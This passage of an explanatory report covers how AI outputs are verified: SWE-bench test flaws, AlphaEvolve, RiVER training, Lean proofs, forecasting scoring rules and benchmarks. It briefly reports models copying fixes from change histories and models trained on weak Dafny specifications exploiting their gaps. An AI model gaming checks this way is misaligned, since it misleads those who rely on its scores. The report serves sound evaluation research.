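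This time the auditors also looked for false passes. The engineers judged that tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The remaining faults, in about a quarter of the benchmark, mostly make a task harder to pass. The best model's score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but the sound tasks and those with weak tests add up to only about 551, so it must have passed at least 36 tasks with some other fault. It may have guessed what the tests required or memorized the fix, or the engineers may have been too strict. The model may also have cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

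OpenAI ran both audits, and it competes on these leaderboards. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggested that the company might have a strategic reason to retire a test whose leaks can inflate its rivals' scores. But the worked examples are public, so anyone can check them. There is also some independent support from a participant in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, who audited the whole set and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

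Both benchmarks reuse tests written by programmers who wanted to protect a particular change and could settle any ambiguity by talking to each other. For a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, people write both the problems and the tests specifically for the benchmark. This should reduce the mismatch, but each problem costs much more.

### Searching for a better score

Tests only give a pass or fail, and someone has to know what counts as a pass. For many programming problems, a computer can instead measure how good a solution is, even if nobody knows the best one. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, a program must find a short route through a list of cities. It is easy to check that a route visits every city once and to add up its length, but finding the shortest route may be infeasible.

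AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced in May 2025, uses such a score to search for better programs. Its language models keep the same weights throughout, and only the collection of programs improves:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.
2. A language model receives some of the better programs found so far and writes modified versions.
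3. The system compiles and runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The system adds the highest-ranked correct programs to its collection and returns to step 2.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system also preserves some variety among the programs, for example in their length and complexity. A search that kept only programs similar to the current best one could easily get stuck.

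AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers) with fewer multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) recounts that this record for general number systems stood for over half a century until AlphaEvolve found a method with 48, for matrices of complex numbers.

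Anyone can confirm the result by expanding the formulas and counting the multiplications, without knowing whether 47 is possible. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), which reworked the method to avoid complex numbers, mentions that a similar result was announced before this one.

The score counted multiplications, which are only part of what a computer does. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a refined version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, but doesn't claim a measured improvement in running time. Other uses of AlphaEvolve target practical efficiency more directly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says that algorithms it optimised now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure, a claim outsiders can't easily check.

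Choosing what to score can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they had failed to specify only when they saw its output.

### Training on a score with no known answer

A measured score can also train the model. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) introduced a method for this, called RiVER, in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*. They trained on 12 problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, a competition to write programs that look for good but not necessarily perfect solutions. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs. The contest's evaluator runs them all on the same ten hidden inputs, rejects invalid outputs and scores the rest.

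Feeding these scores directly into GRPO, the training method that compares each answer with the rest of its group, causes trouble because inputs differ in scale. Suppose two programs earn these scores:

| Input | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 9,000 | 8,800 |
| Small, first | 20 | 60 |
| Small, second | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 9,050 | 8,950 |

Program A has the higher total score, although B scores three times as high on both small inputs and only 2% lower on the large one. RiVER avoids this problem by ranking the programs separately on each input. B then ranks first on two of the three inputs, and multiplying all the scores on the large input by a thousand would not change the rankings.

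A second difficulty is that a model may write one excellent program and many variations on an ordinary one. Each variation gets a small reward, but together they can influence the update more than the excellent program does. RiVER therefore rewards the winner much more than the runners-up. On each input, an invalid program gets −1 and an outright winner gets 1. Any other program, with rank r in a group of G, gets

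(G − 1 − r)/(G − 3), limited to the range 0 to 1, minus 0.5.

In a group of 16, second place earns 0.5, eighth place 0.04 and last place −0.5. Tied programs each get the average of their ranks, so two that tie for first place earn 0.5 each instead of 1. If one program wins and the other 15 tie, each of those 15 has rank 9 and gets −0.04, so repeating the same ordinary program earns nothing. A program's advantage in GRPO is its average score over the ten inputs.

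The table compares two small models before training, after training on raw scores, and after training with RiVER. ALE-Bench contains contest problems of the same type as the training set. The other benchmarks contain ordinary programming problems with pass-or-fail tests.

| Model and training | ALE-Bench rating | LiveCodeBench v5 (%) | LiveCodeBench v6 (%) | USACO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 845 | 56.1 | 49.2 | 40.4 |
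| Raw scores | 903 | 56.7 | 49.3 | 40.2 |
| RiVER | 987 | 58.3 | 51.4 | 43.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, untrained | 805 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 32.4 |
| Raw scores | 886 | 53.3 | 48.0 | 32.8 |
| RiVER | 962 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 34.3 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that raw scores improve contest ratings but don't carry over to ordinary programming. That fits the Qwen model, which barely changed on the pass-or-fail problems, but the GLM model gained 4.1 points on LiveCodeBench v5 from raw scores alone, most of what it gained with RiVER. Ranking has a consistent advantage across both models and all four tests, but the gains on ordinary problems are only 2 to 6 points.

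RiVER's reward is purely relative. The best of 16 poor programs gets the same reward as the best of 16 excellent ones, so a developer can't use the training reward to track progress. The developer can use the contest scores instead, as optimisation benchmarks do.

### The case for proofs

Tests and scores cover only the inputs that someone tried. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore argue that coding benchmarks should require a formal proof along with the program. They see test-based benchmarks as stuck in a cycle in which models saturate a benchmark, researchers find bugs in the passing solutions, and new tests catch those bugs but miss the next kind. Better tests can make a benchmark good enough for practical use, but they can't guarantee that a program is correct on an unlimited range of inputs. A proof can, even for properties that no general procedure can decide, such as whether a program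 stops, because the checker only has to verify the proof it is given.

To see how often current models could write such proofs, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 the tasks from two Lean benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench. Each task is to write one small function, and comes with a formal specification and tests. The model first wrote the function. If the function compiled and passed the tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct, and then up to 50 to prove it wrong.

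| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Passed tests, proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed tests, no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |
| Total | 189 | 189 | 153 | 153 |

Most functions that passed the tests were proved neither correct nor incorrect. But Amrollahi and colleagues found no wrong functions among those that passed, and they concede that most of the unproved ones are probably correct. The results are good evidence that these models struggled to write proofs, but they provide little evidence about how often wrong code passes tests.

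The SymPy bug is better evidence for that. It is one of six bugs from projects in SWE-bench that the team formalised in Lean. In each case, the project's own tests accepted the faulty code, but the team's specification distinguishes it from the repaired version. The specifications have a median length of 28 lines. However, the team wrote them after the bugs were known and chose the six from about twenty attempts. Anyone who knew about the derangement bug could also have caught it with one more test, on the list [1, 0].

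Models have since become much better at writing proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, May 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean programming tasks when allowed 50 model calls per task. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, October 2026) described EasyProver, which runs Anthropic's Fable 5 as a team of agents that divide up a proof. EasyProver proved or refuted the statements in all 189 Verina tasks. The setups differ, because EasyProver started from fixed statements while the earlier models had to prove things about programs they had just written. Still, we can no longer learn much about the best systems from failures to find proofs on Verina, and proof benchmarks evidently saturate like any others.

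Ganguly and colleagues responded by generating harder tasks from ordinary programs. An AI agent wrote solutions to 2,356 practice problems in Rust, a language popular for software that must be fast and secure. The tool Aeneas translated each program into Lean, and the team ran both versions on the same inputs. For 2,045 of the problems, the Rust program passed its tests and the Lean version matched its outputs. A second agent then wrote 11,533 candidate specifications for these programs, and EasyProver tried to prove or refute a sample of 2,000.

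Proofs about translated programs must cover details that mathematicians usually ignore. In the Lean version, an addition that might overflow returns either a number or an explicit failure, and a proof that the program always finishes must show that the failure can't occur. The midpoint bug in Java's binary search would block such a proof.

With 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of the 2,000 (52.7%) and refuted none. It did best on specifications of edge cases (84.1%) and worst on explicit contracts (31.0%), which state what a program requires of its input and promises about its output. Some of the 943 unresolved statements may be false. The team had already removed statements that a quick search for counterexamples could refute, but that search can miss rare counterexamples. The proof rate therefore doesn't show how many failures come from weak proving and how many from bad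 specifications.

The proofs also concern the Lean translation. The evidence that it matches the Rust program comes from Aeneas and from the finite set of inputs that the team compared, so this step still relies partly on testing.

### Who writes the specification

The main objection to proofs is that someone still has to write down what the program should do. Formal mathematics has the same fidelity problem, and programs may be harder to specify than theorems. The Lean specification for the derangement bug requires only that any candidate the function accepts differ from the original in every position. A function that rejects every candidate meets that requirement, so a model could deliver a useless program and prove it correct. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to capture only the property that the bug violated.

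Also requiring the function to accept every such candidate rules out the useless program but leaves a subtler gap. The specification compares the two lists item by item and stops at the end of the shorter one. An empty candidate has no items that could match, so it would count as a derangement of any list. The specification must also require the candidate to be a rearrangement of the original.

Models trained on weak specifications do learn to exploit the gaps in them. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were partly exploiting specifications that didn't fully define the intended task. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and trained again, letting the model revise its work after feedback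 from the verifier. The pass rate then rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The 31.1% figure is the more believable measure of skill at writing verified programs, but the two runs used different tasks and methods, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much of the first came from exploiting the specifications.

Amrollahi and colleagues reply that a specification is easier to review than a test suite because it states the intended behaviour in one place. Reviewers may disagree about whether it captures the right intention, but not about what it literally requires. Experts would need to review each specification only once, and every later model could use it. In *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure*, Galois, a company that sells formal verification, also calls for benchmarks based on real software, with the tasks kept secret.

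This addresses weak specifications better than overly strict ones. Many SWE-bench tests were flawed because they required details that the description never mentioned. A theorem about a function called `get_annotation` would reject a correct solution that used a different function name, just as the original tests did. Whoever writes the specification still has to decide which details matter, and the issue reports behind SWE-bench often leave that unclear.

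The work can be worth it for software that many people depend on. Amazon's authorisation language Cedar, used to define who may do what in an application, has a formal specification in Lean. As Tan describes, its developers also test that specification against the Rust program that customers use.

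## Scoring forecasts against what happened

In event forecasting, a model uses what was known up to a certain date to estimate the probability of an event. Nobody has to write a specification or an answer key, because the outcome can be looked up later. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the task with the example of whether SpaceX would complete an orbital flight before June 2024, which was unknown on 31 December 2023 but easy to check six months later.

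A model can't have memorised the answer to a forecasting question, because the answer doesn't exist yet. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, a continuously updated benchmark based on this principle. Metaculus says that developers can't train models on the test directly, and that the benchmark avoids saturation because its questions can keep getting harder. People still have to write each question and the rule for deciding its outcome, and a vague rule can produce a wrong verdict.

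### Why an honest forecast has the best expected score

A verifier for forecasts has to score the probability, because a forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. The Brier score does this by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the true probability is q. The score is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so on average it is

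q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q. The second term remains even for a perfect forecaster, because the event itself is uncertain. With q = 0.7, four possible reports do as follows:

| Report | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
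| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters do best on average by reporting their true beliefs. One example is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

Small changes to a scoring rule can remove the incentive to report honestly. Developers often treat any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.0005, a forecaster who reports 0 then loses no more than one who reports 0.0005 when the outcome happens, and does slightly better when it doesn't.

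A reward for being right has a more serious flaw. Suppose a model receives 1 for naming the outcome that happens and 0 otherwise. If the true probability of "yes" is q = 0.7, a model that answers "yes" in 70% of its attempts averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always answers "yes" averages 0.70. Training therefore pushes the model to answer "yes" every time, as if it were certain, whether the true probability is 55% or 99%.

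Rewarding a model with the probability it gave to the actual outcome encourages overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of p has an expected reward of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1.

### Training on market questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while it was open, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and used the negative Brier score as the reward. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes. Later runs added about 100,000 computer-generated questions.

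The test used 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The table also gives the calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with a modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
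| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with a learned baseline. A model trained with ReMax on the 10,000 real questions alone scored 0.199, so much of the lead over o1 came from the additional questions and from combining several answers. The market price was still a far better forecast than any of the models produced.

Turtel and colleagues also simulated trading. For each question, a program compared the model's probability with the market price, then bought one share on the side the model favoured, at one cent above the price. The ReMax ensemble made $52 on bets costing $433, the modified GRPO model made $54 on $428, and o1 made $39.

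A model can have a worse Brier score than the market and still profit from betting against it. Suppose an event has a true probability of 60%, the market price is 50 cents and the model's forecast is 90%. The model's expected Brier score is 0.33 and the market's is 0.25, but the model pays 50 cents for a share worth 60 cents on average. Overshooting the true probability doesn't reduce the expected profit on a single share, because the model only has to be right about whether that probability is above or below the price.

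The ensemble earned almost all its profit on questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where the market was confident, its bets did no better than chance.

### When the training method undoes the score

Training with standard GRPO made the same model overconfident, even though the reward was proper. Without other safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, it wrote that this was "improbable" and then gave a probability of 0.000.

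Turtel and colleagues removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but the model then sometimes mixed Chinese into its English or wrote gibberish. The researchers had to penalise this in later runs.

To see why the division matters, suppose the true probability is 70%, and half of the model's answers are 0.7 and half are 0.9. The same outcome determines the scores of all the answers in a group.

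| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 |
| Lead of 0.9 over 0.7 | +0.08 | −0.32 |
| Same lead, in standard deviations | +2 | −2 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the average advantage of forecasting 0.9 over the honest 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.32 = −0.04, so training favours the honest forecast. With the division, it is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.8, so training favours the overconfident one. The division removes the extra penalty for being confident and wrong, and what remains is close to a reward for being right.

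Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove a general version of this for questions with any number of outcomes. Subtracting the group's average reward leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged. With the division and a large group, training behaves as if the probability of outcome k were proportional to

qₖ / σₖ,

where qₖ is its true probability and σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's answers would get if k happened. In the example, σ is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, so training aims at a probability of about 90% instead of 70%. Other spreads of answers can distort forecasts in other directions, including towards too little confidence.

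### Training a model to look for evidence

Turtel and colleagues chose the headlines their model was given. Real forecasters have to find their own evidence, and two studies from 2026 trained models to do the same.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a model on questions about events that haven't happened yet. Each day the system collects about 2,000 questions from 72 websites and keeps 500, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on a given date. At 20:00 the model searches the web and gives probabilities. At 20:30 the next day, a program looks up the outcomes, calculates Brier rewards and uses GRPO to update the model.

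Han and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days, then tested the version from each day on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose, while the Brier score and calibration error fell. The trained models also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they had not been trained on. On some days they did better than GPT-5.4 with web search, although this comparison used at most 50 questions a day.

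FutureWorld doesn't block prediction market sites, so the models could also look up forecasts there. They may have improved partly by learning to find and copy those forecasts, a skill that is useful but won't help with questions that no market covers.

In AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model searches a news archive limited to articles published by the forecast date. It forecast most events on several dates, so the same outcome could be used to score an early forecast made with little evidence and a later one made with more. GLM-4.5-Air was released before any of the forecast dates, so it could not have memorised the outcomes.

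The table shows results on two benchmarks for March to May 2026. Many questions have more than two possible answers, so the Brier score here adds up the squared errors for every possible answer to a question and runs from 0 to 2. These scores can't be compared with those in Turtel's study.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo accuracy (%) | Forecast-Dojo Brier | FutureX accuracy (%) | FutureX Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
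| Equal probability for every answer | 22.9 | 0.771 | 30.6 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6 | 0.731 | 51.3 | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2 | 0.668 | 53.2 | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5 | 0.626 | 57.9 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0 | 0.624 | 58.9 | 0.497 |

Before training, the model picked the right answer almost twice as often as chance. But its Brier score on Forecast-Dojo was only slightly better than the score from giving every answer the same probability, because its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

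To find out what had improved, Ye and colleagues took the articles each version had found and gave them to several models that couldn't search. These models' Brier scores were 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained version's articles than with the other version's. When both versions read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities. The trained version was also 0.035 better when it saw only the question, so some of the gain didn't depend on evidence.

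The Polymarket crowd still forecast better than the model after training. As a geometric average, the probability the model gave to the eventual outcome rose from about half of the crowd's to about two-thirds of it.

Ye and colleagues also tested GRPO's division by the standard deviation directly, with four otherwise matched training runs:

| Reward | Brier with division | Brier without | Unusable answers with division | Unusable answers without |
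|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

An unusable answer gets the worst possible score of 2. Without those answers, the gap in the first row shrinks from 0.09 to about 0.04, while the gap in the second row stays at about 0.09. Among usable forecasts, accuracy didn't differ significantly in either pair, so the division mainly made the probabilities worse. The confidence intervals cover only variation between questions, so they don't show how much the results would differ if training were repeated.

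### How little one outcome reveals

Forecasts satisfy Wei's condition that everyone should agree on the right answer, but they are slow to verify and their scores are noisy. An event with a 70% chance happens seven times out of ten, and whenever it does, a forecast of 100% scores better than a forecast of 70%. Training on a single such question will therefore usually teach a model to be overconfident. As with random checker errors, the model learns the right probabilities only over many questions.

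The number of questions depends on how wrong the worse forecaster is. Suppose every event has probability q, one forecaster reports q, and another is off by d. Their average scores differ by d², while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 2d√(q(1 − q)). The gap reaches 1.96 standard errors when the number of questions is

n = (1.96 × 2√(q(1 − q)) / d)².

With q = 0.7, that takes 36 questions if the second forecaster says 100%, about 320 if they say 80%, and about 1,290 if they say 75%. Halving the second forecaster's error quadruples the number of questions needed.

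For real forecasters, researchers can estimate the standard deviation from the scores. If the difference between two forecasters has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question, a gap of 0.01 in Brier score needs

(1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 860 questions.

Even then, a real gap of 0.01 would reach the threshold only about half the time, because the measured gap will be smaller than the true one as often as it is larger. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,760 questions. In Turtel's study, which used 1,265 questions, the ensemble's lead of 0.011 over o1 was significant, but the other trained model's lead of 0.010 was not.

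These calculations assume independent questions, but ten questions about one election may all turn on the same surprise.

### Late answers, leaks and easy questions

Waiting for outcomes limits what developers can use for training. FutureWorld uses only questions about events that should be settled by the next day. Even so, over five days its program couldn't find outcomes for 35.65% of the questions on time. Han and colleagues discard those questions, even though many answers would have appeared later. For events several years away, a model can learn only from old questions or from shorter-term ones that may require different skills.

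Questions that have already been resolved provide thousands of outcomes at once, but information about those outcomes can leak into the test. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The model may have learned the outcome during training, or the material it is given for the forecast may contain information from after the forecast date. For example, a news site may update an article without changing the date on it.

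Leaked answers helped discredit early claims that models forecast nearly as well as superforecasters. Lee and colleagues recount that reviewers of several 2024 studies making these claims found questions about events from before the models' training cut-off, search results from after the outcome, and samples too small to support the conclusions. *AI forecasting in 2026* still expresses distrust of claims of parity that rely on old questions.

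A subtler leak comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a researcher in June collects all the settled questions of the form "Will this happen before the end of the year?" Most will have the answer "yes", because a "no" isn't certain until December. A model that always predicts "yes" would look excellent. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions whose original closing date had passed. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, look for news items that gave away the outcome, and dropped those questions.

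Live tests remove these leaks, but easy questions can still make a forecaster look more skilled than it is. If 5% of the events in a set happen, a program that answers 5% every time, without reading the questions, gets an average Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. That is much better than Polymarket's 0.151 in Turtel's study. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions, or after a correction for difficulty.

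Easy questions also weaken training. Lee and colleagues warn that a model can earn a good reward for a yes-or-no forecast without sound reasoning, since a guess has a fair chance of being right. They suggest adding rewards for intermediate questions.

### AI against crowds, markets and superforecasters

The best AI systems now forecast short-term public events about as well as leading human forecasters, though the evidence doesn't show which are better. AI systems are usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

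ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, directly compares human and model forecasts. According to Epoch AI, half of its questions come from prediction markets, and the other half are generated automatically from databases, such as economic statistics. In the first results, from summer 2024, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), compared with 0.121 for the median forecast of the general public, 0.122 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.133 for GPT-4o.

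By July 2026 the gap between AI models and superforecasters had apparently closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, which does not establish that they are equally accurate.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on the questions AI models answer now. The institute acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. Settling it would require superforecasters and models to answer the same new questions. An earlier Good Judgment post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, points out that most of the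 questions with known outcomes are short-term.

Market prices are a harder standard. On its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price, so a model can do well by repeating it. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, looked for forecasters that did better than the price. As of 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of comparisons. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest.

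*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published preprint from Vaticinus Research, analyzes 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It finds that leading models add close to no information to a liquid market's price, and that the amount hasn't increased as models have grown. It also finds that superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but only one round of human forecasts was available, which is little evidence for so large a difference.

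Some developers nevertheless report profits from real markets. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a fund that the startup FutureSearch runs on the prediction market Kalshi. The fund started with $100,000 and had gained 6% since June. A developer at another startup, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

This is consistent with the ForecastBench results, because a trader can bet only on the few questions where the price looks wrong, while ForecastBench scores all of them. The larger profit, equivalent to doubling the stake nearly 16 times, is hard to interpret. It became news because it was exceptional, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and we can't tell how much was luck without the results of everyone who tried something similar.

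Metaculus compares AI systems with its own professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the AI systems trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, with no sign that the gap was steadily narrowing. The 95% intervals for those quarters are wide and overlap (0.7 to 21.8 points and 11.4 to 28.6). In February 2026, Metaculus still rated the professionals ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. It expected AI to pass the wider Metaculus community by April 2026.

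On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and forecasters earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the truth and the longer they stayed close. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

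The victory is good evidence that AI can compete with strong amateur forecasters, but weaker evidence about the best human forecasters, who don't necessarily enter the Cup. With hundreds of entrants, the winner was probably lucky as well as skilful. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results", even though its author works with Preseen and has reason to promote such successes. Still, the author now considers AI close to human performance, but didn't a year earlier.

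Other kinds of questions remain largely untested. The Cup covers four months, and a forecaster at the startup Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge on forecasts that span years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points to conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

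### Whether forecasting can saturate

A perfect score on an exam with a sound answer key is 100%, but nobody knows the best possible Brier score for a set of forecasting questions. It is the average of q(1 − q) over all the questions, where q is the true probability of each event, and those probabilities are unknown. If the leading models all score 0.09, they may have reached the best possible score, or they may all be missing the same evidence.

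Researchers can measure part of a forecaster's error without knowing q. A standard formula, which Ye and colleagues use, splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty.

The reliability error measures how far stated probabilities differ from observed frequencies, and its best value is zero. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events are. If 40% of them happen, it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is the score for answering 40% every time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The highest resolution a model could achieve is unknown, and a model with no reliability error can still have a lot of room to improve its resolution.

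The limit also depends on what the forecaster can find out. Preseen's system once read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government PDFs for a Metaculus question. A forecaster with those results would give a different probability from one without them, and both could be honest and well calibrated. Ye and colleagues therefore measure both the gap between what was available to find and what the model found, and the gap between what it found and what it reports. Better searching can keep improving scores after a model has learned to report its beliefs accurately.

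Metaculus's claim that harder questions will prevent saturation is therefore only partly right. Harder questions help distinguish better forecasters when the evidence is difficult to find or interpret, but not when the outcome is close to random. A benchmark of fair coin tosses would be extremely hard, but it couldn't show who forecasts better, because every sensible forecaster would give each toss 50% and get a Brier score of 0.25.

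A forecasting benchmark can also stop distinguishing between models before they reach the limit. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one model forecasts exactly 70% while another is off by one percentage point. By the earlier formula, it takes about 32,000 independent questions to tell them apart. There may not be that many questions worth asking within a model's useful life.

When several top forecasters have similar scores, researchers can sometimes show that better forecasts are possible. If the average of their forecasts reliably does better than any one of them, the forecasters had not used all the available evidence. Otherwise, they may have reached the limit or may share the same mistakes. For weather, physics provides an estimate of the limit, because chaos in the atmosphere makes forecasts little better than random after about 15 days. Politics and economics have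 no such theory, so the best score anyone has reliably achieved shows only that the limit is at least that good.

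## Physical experiments and repairs as a test

A forecaster has to wait for an event, but someone repairing a machine can change something and see what happens. Troubleshooting repeats five steps:

1. Notice a symptom.
2. List the faults that could cause it.
3. Run a test whose result depends on which fault is present.
4. Repair the fault that the test points to.
5. Check whether the machine works, and return to step 2 if it doesn't.

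A machine that works after a repair is strong evidence, because the result doesn't depend on how convincing the diagnosis sounded. The check needs no answer key and takes seconds on a simple device, so such repairs would count as easily verified tasks under Wei's verifier's law.

### A repair with a known answer

Suppose an examiner stops a torch from lighting by sticking clear tape over a battery contact, then asks a model to tell a helper how to fix the torch. The model puts the chance of flat batteries at 70%, a blocked contact at 20% and a broken bulb at 10%.

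Pressing the switch again would be useless, because the torch would stay dark with any of the three faults. A better test is to move the batteries to a second torch that is known to work. If the second torch lights, the batteries are fine, and the chance of a blocked contact rises to 0.2/0.3, or 67%. The bulb also works in the second torch, which rules it out. The helper then inspects the contacts and removes the tape, and the first torch lights.

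Because the examiner planted the fault, they can grade the diagnosis as well as the repair. If they didn't know what the fault was, a model that fixed the problem by having every part replaced would look as good as one that found the fault.

Suppose another model guesses that the batteries are flat. The helper slides in new ones, which scrape off the tape as they go in. The torch lights, and the model reports that flat batteries were the cause. This repair passes the same final check even though the diagnosis is wrong. Putting the old batteries back would expose the mistake, because the torch would still light. In the correct repair, putting the tape back would make the torch go dark again. Undoing a repair is therefore a stronger check on the diagnosis than seeing the machine work.

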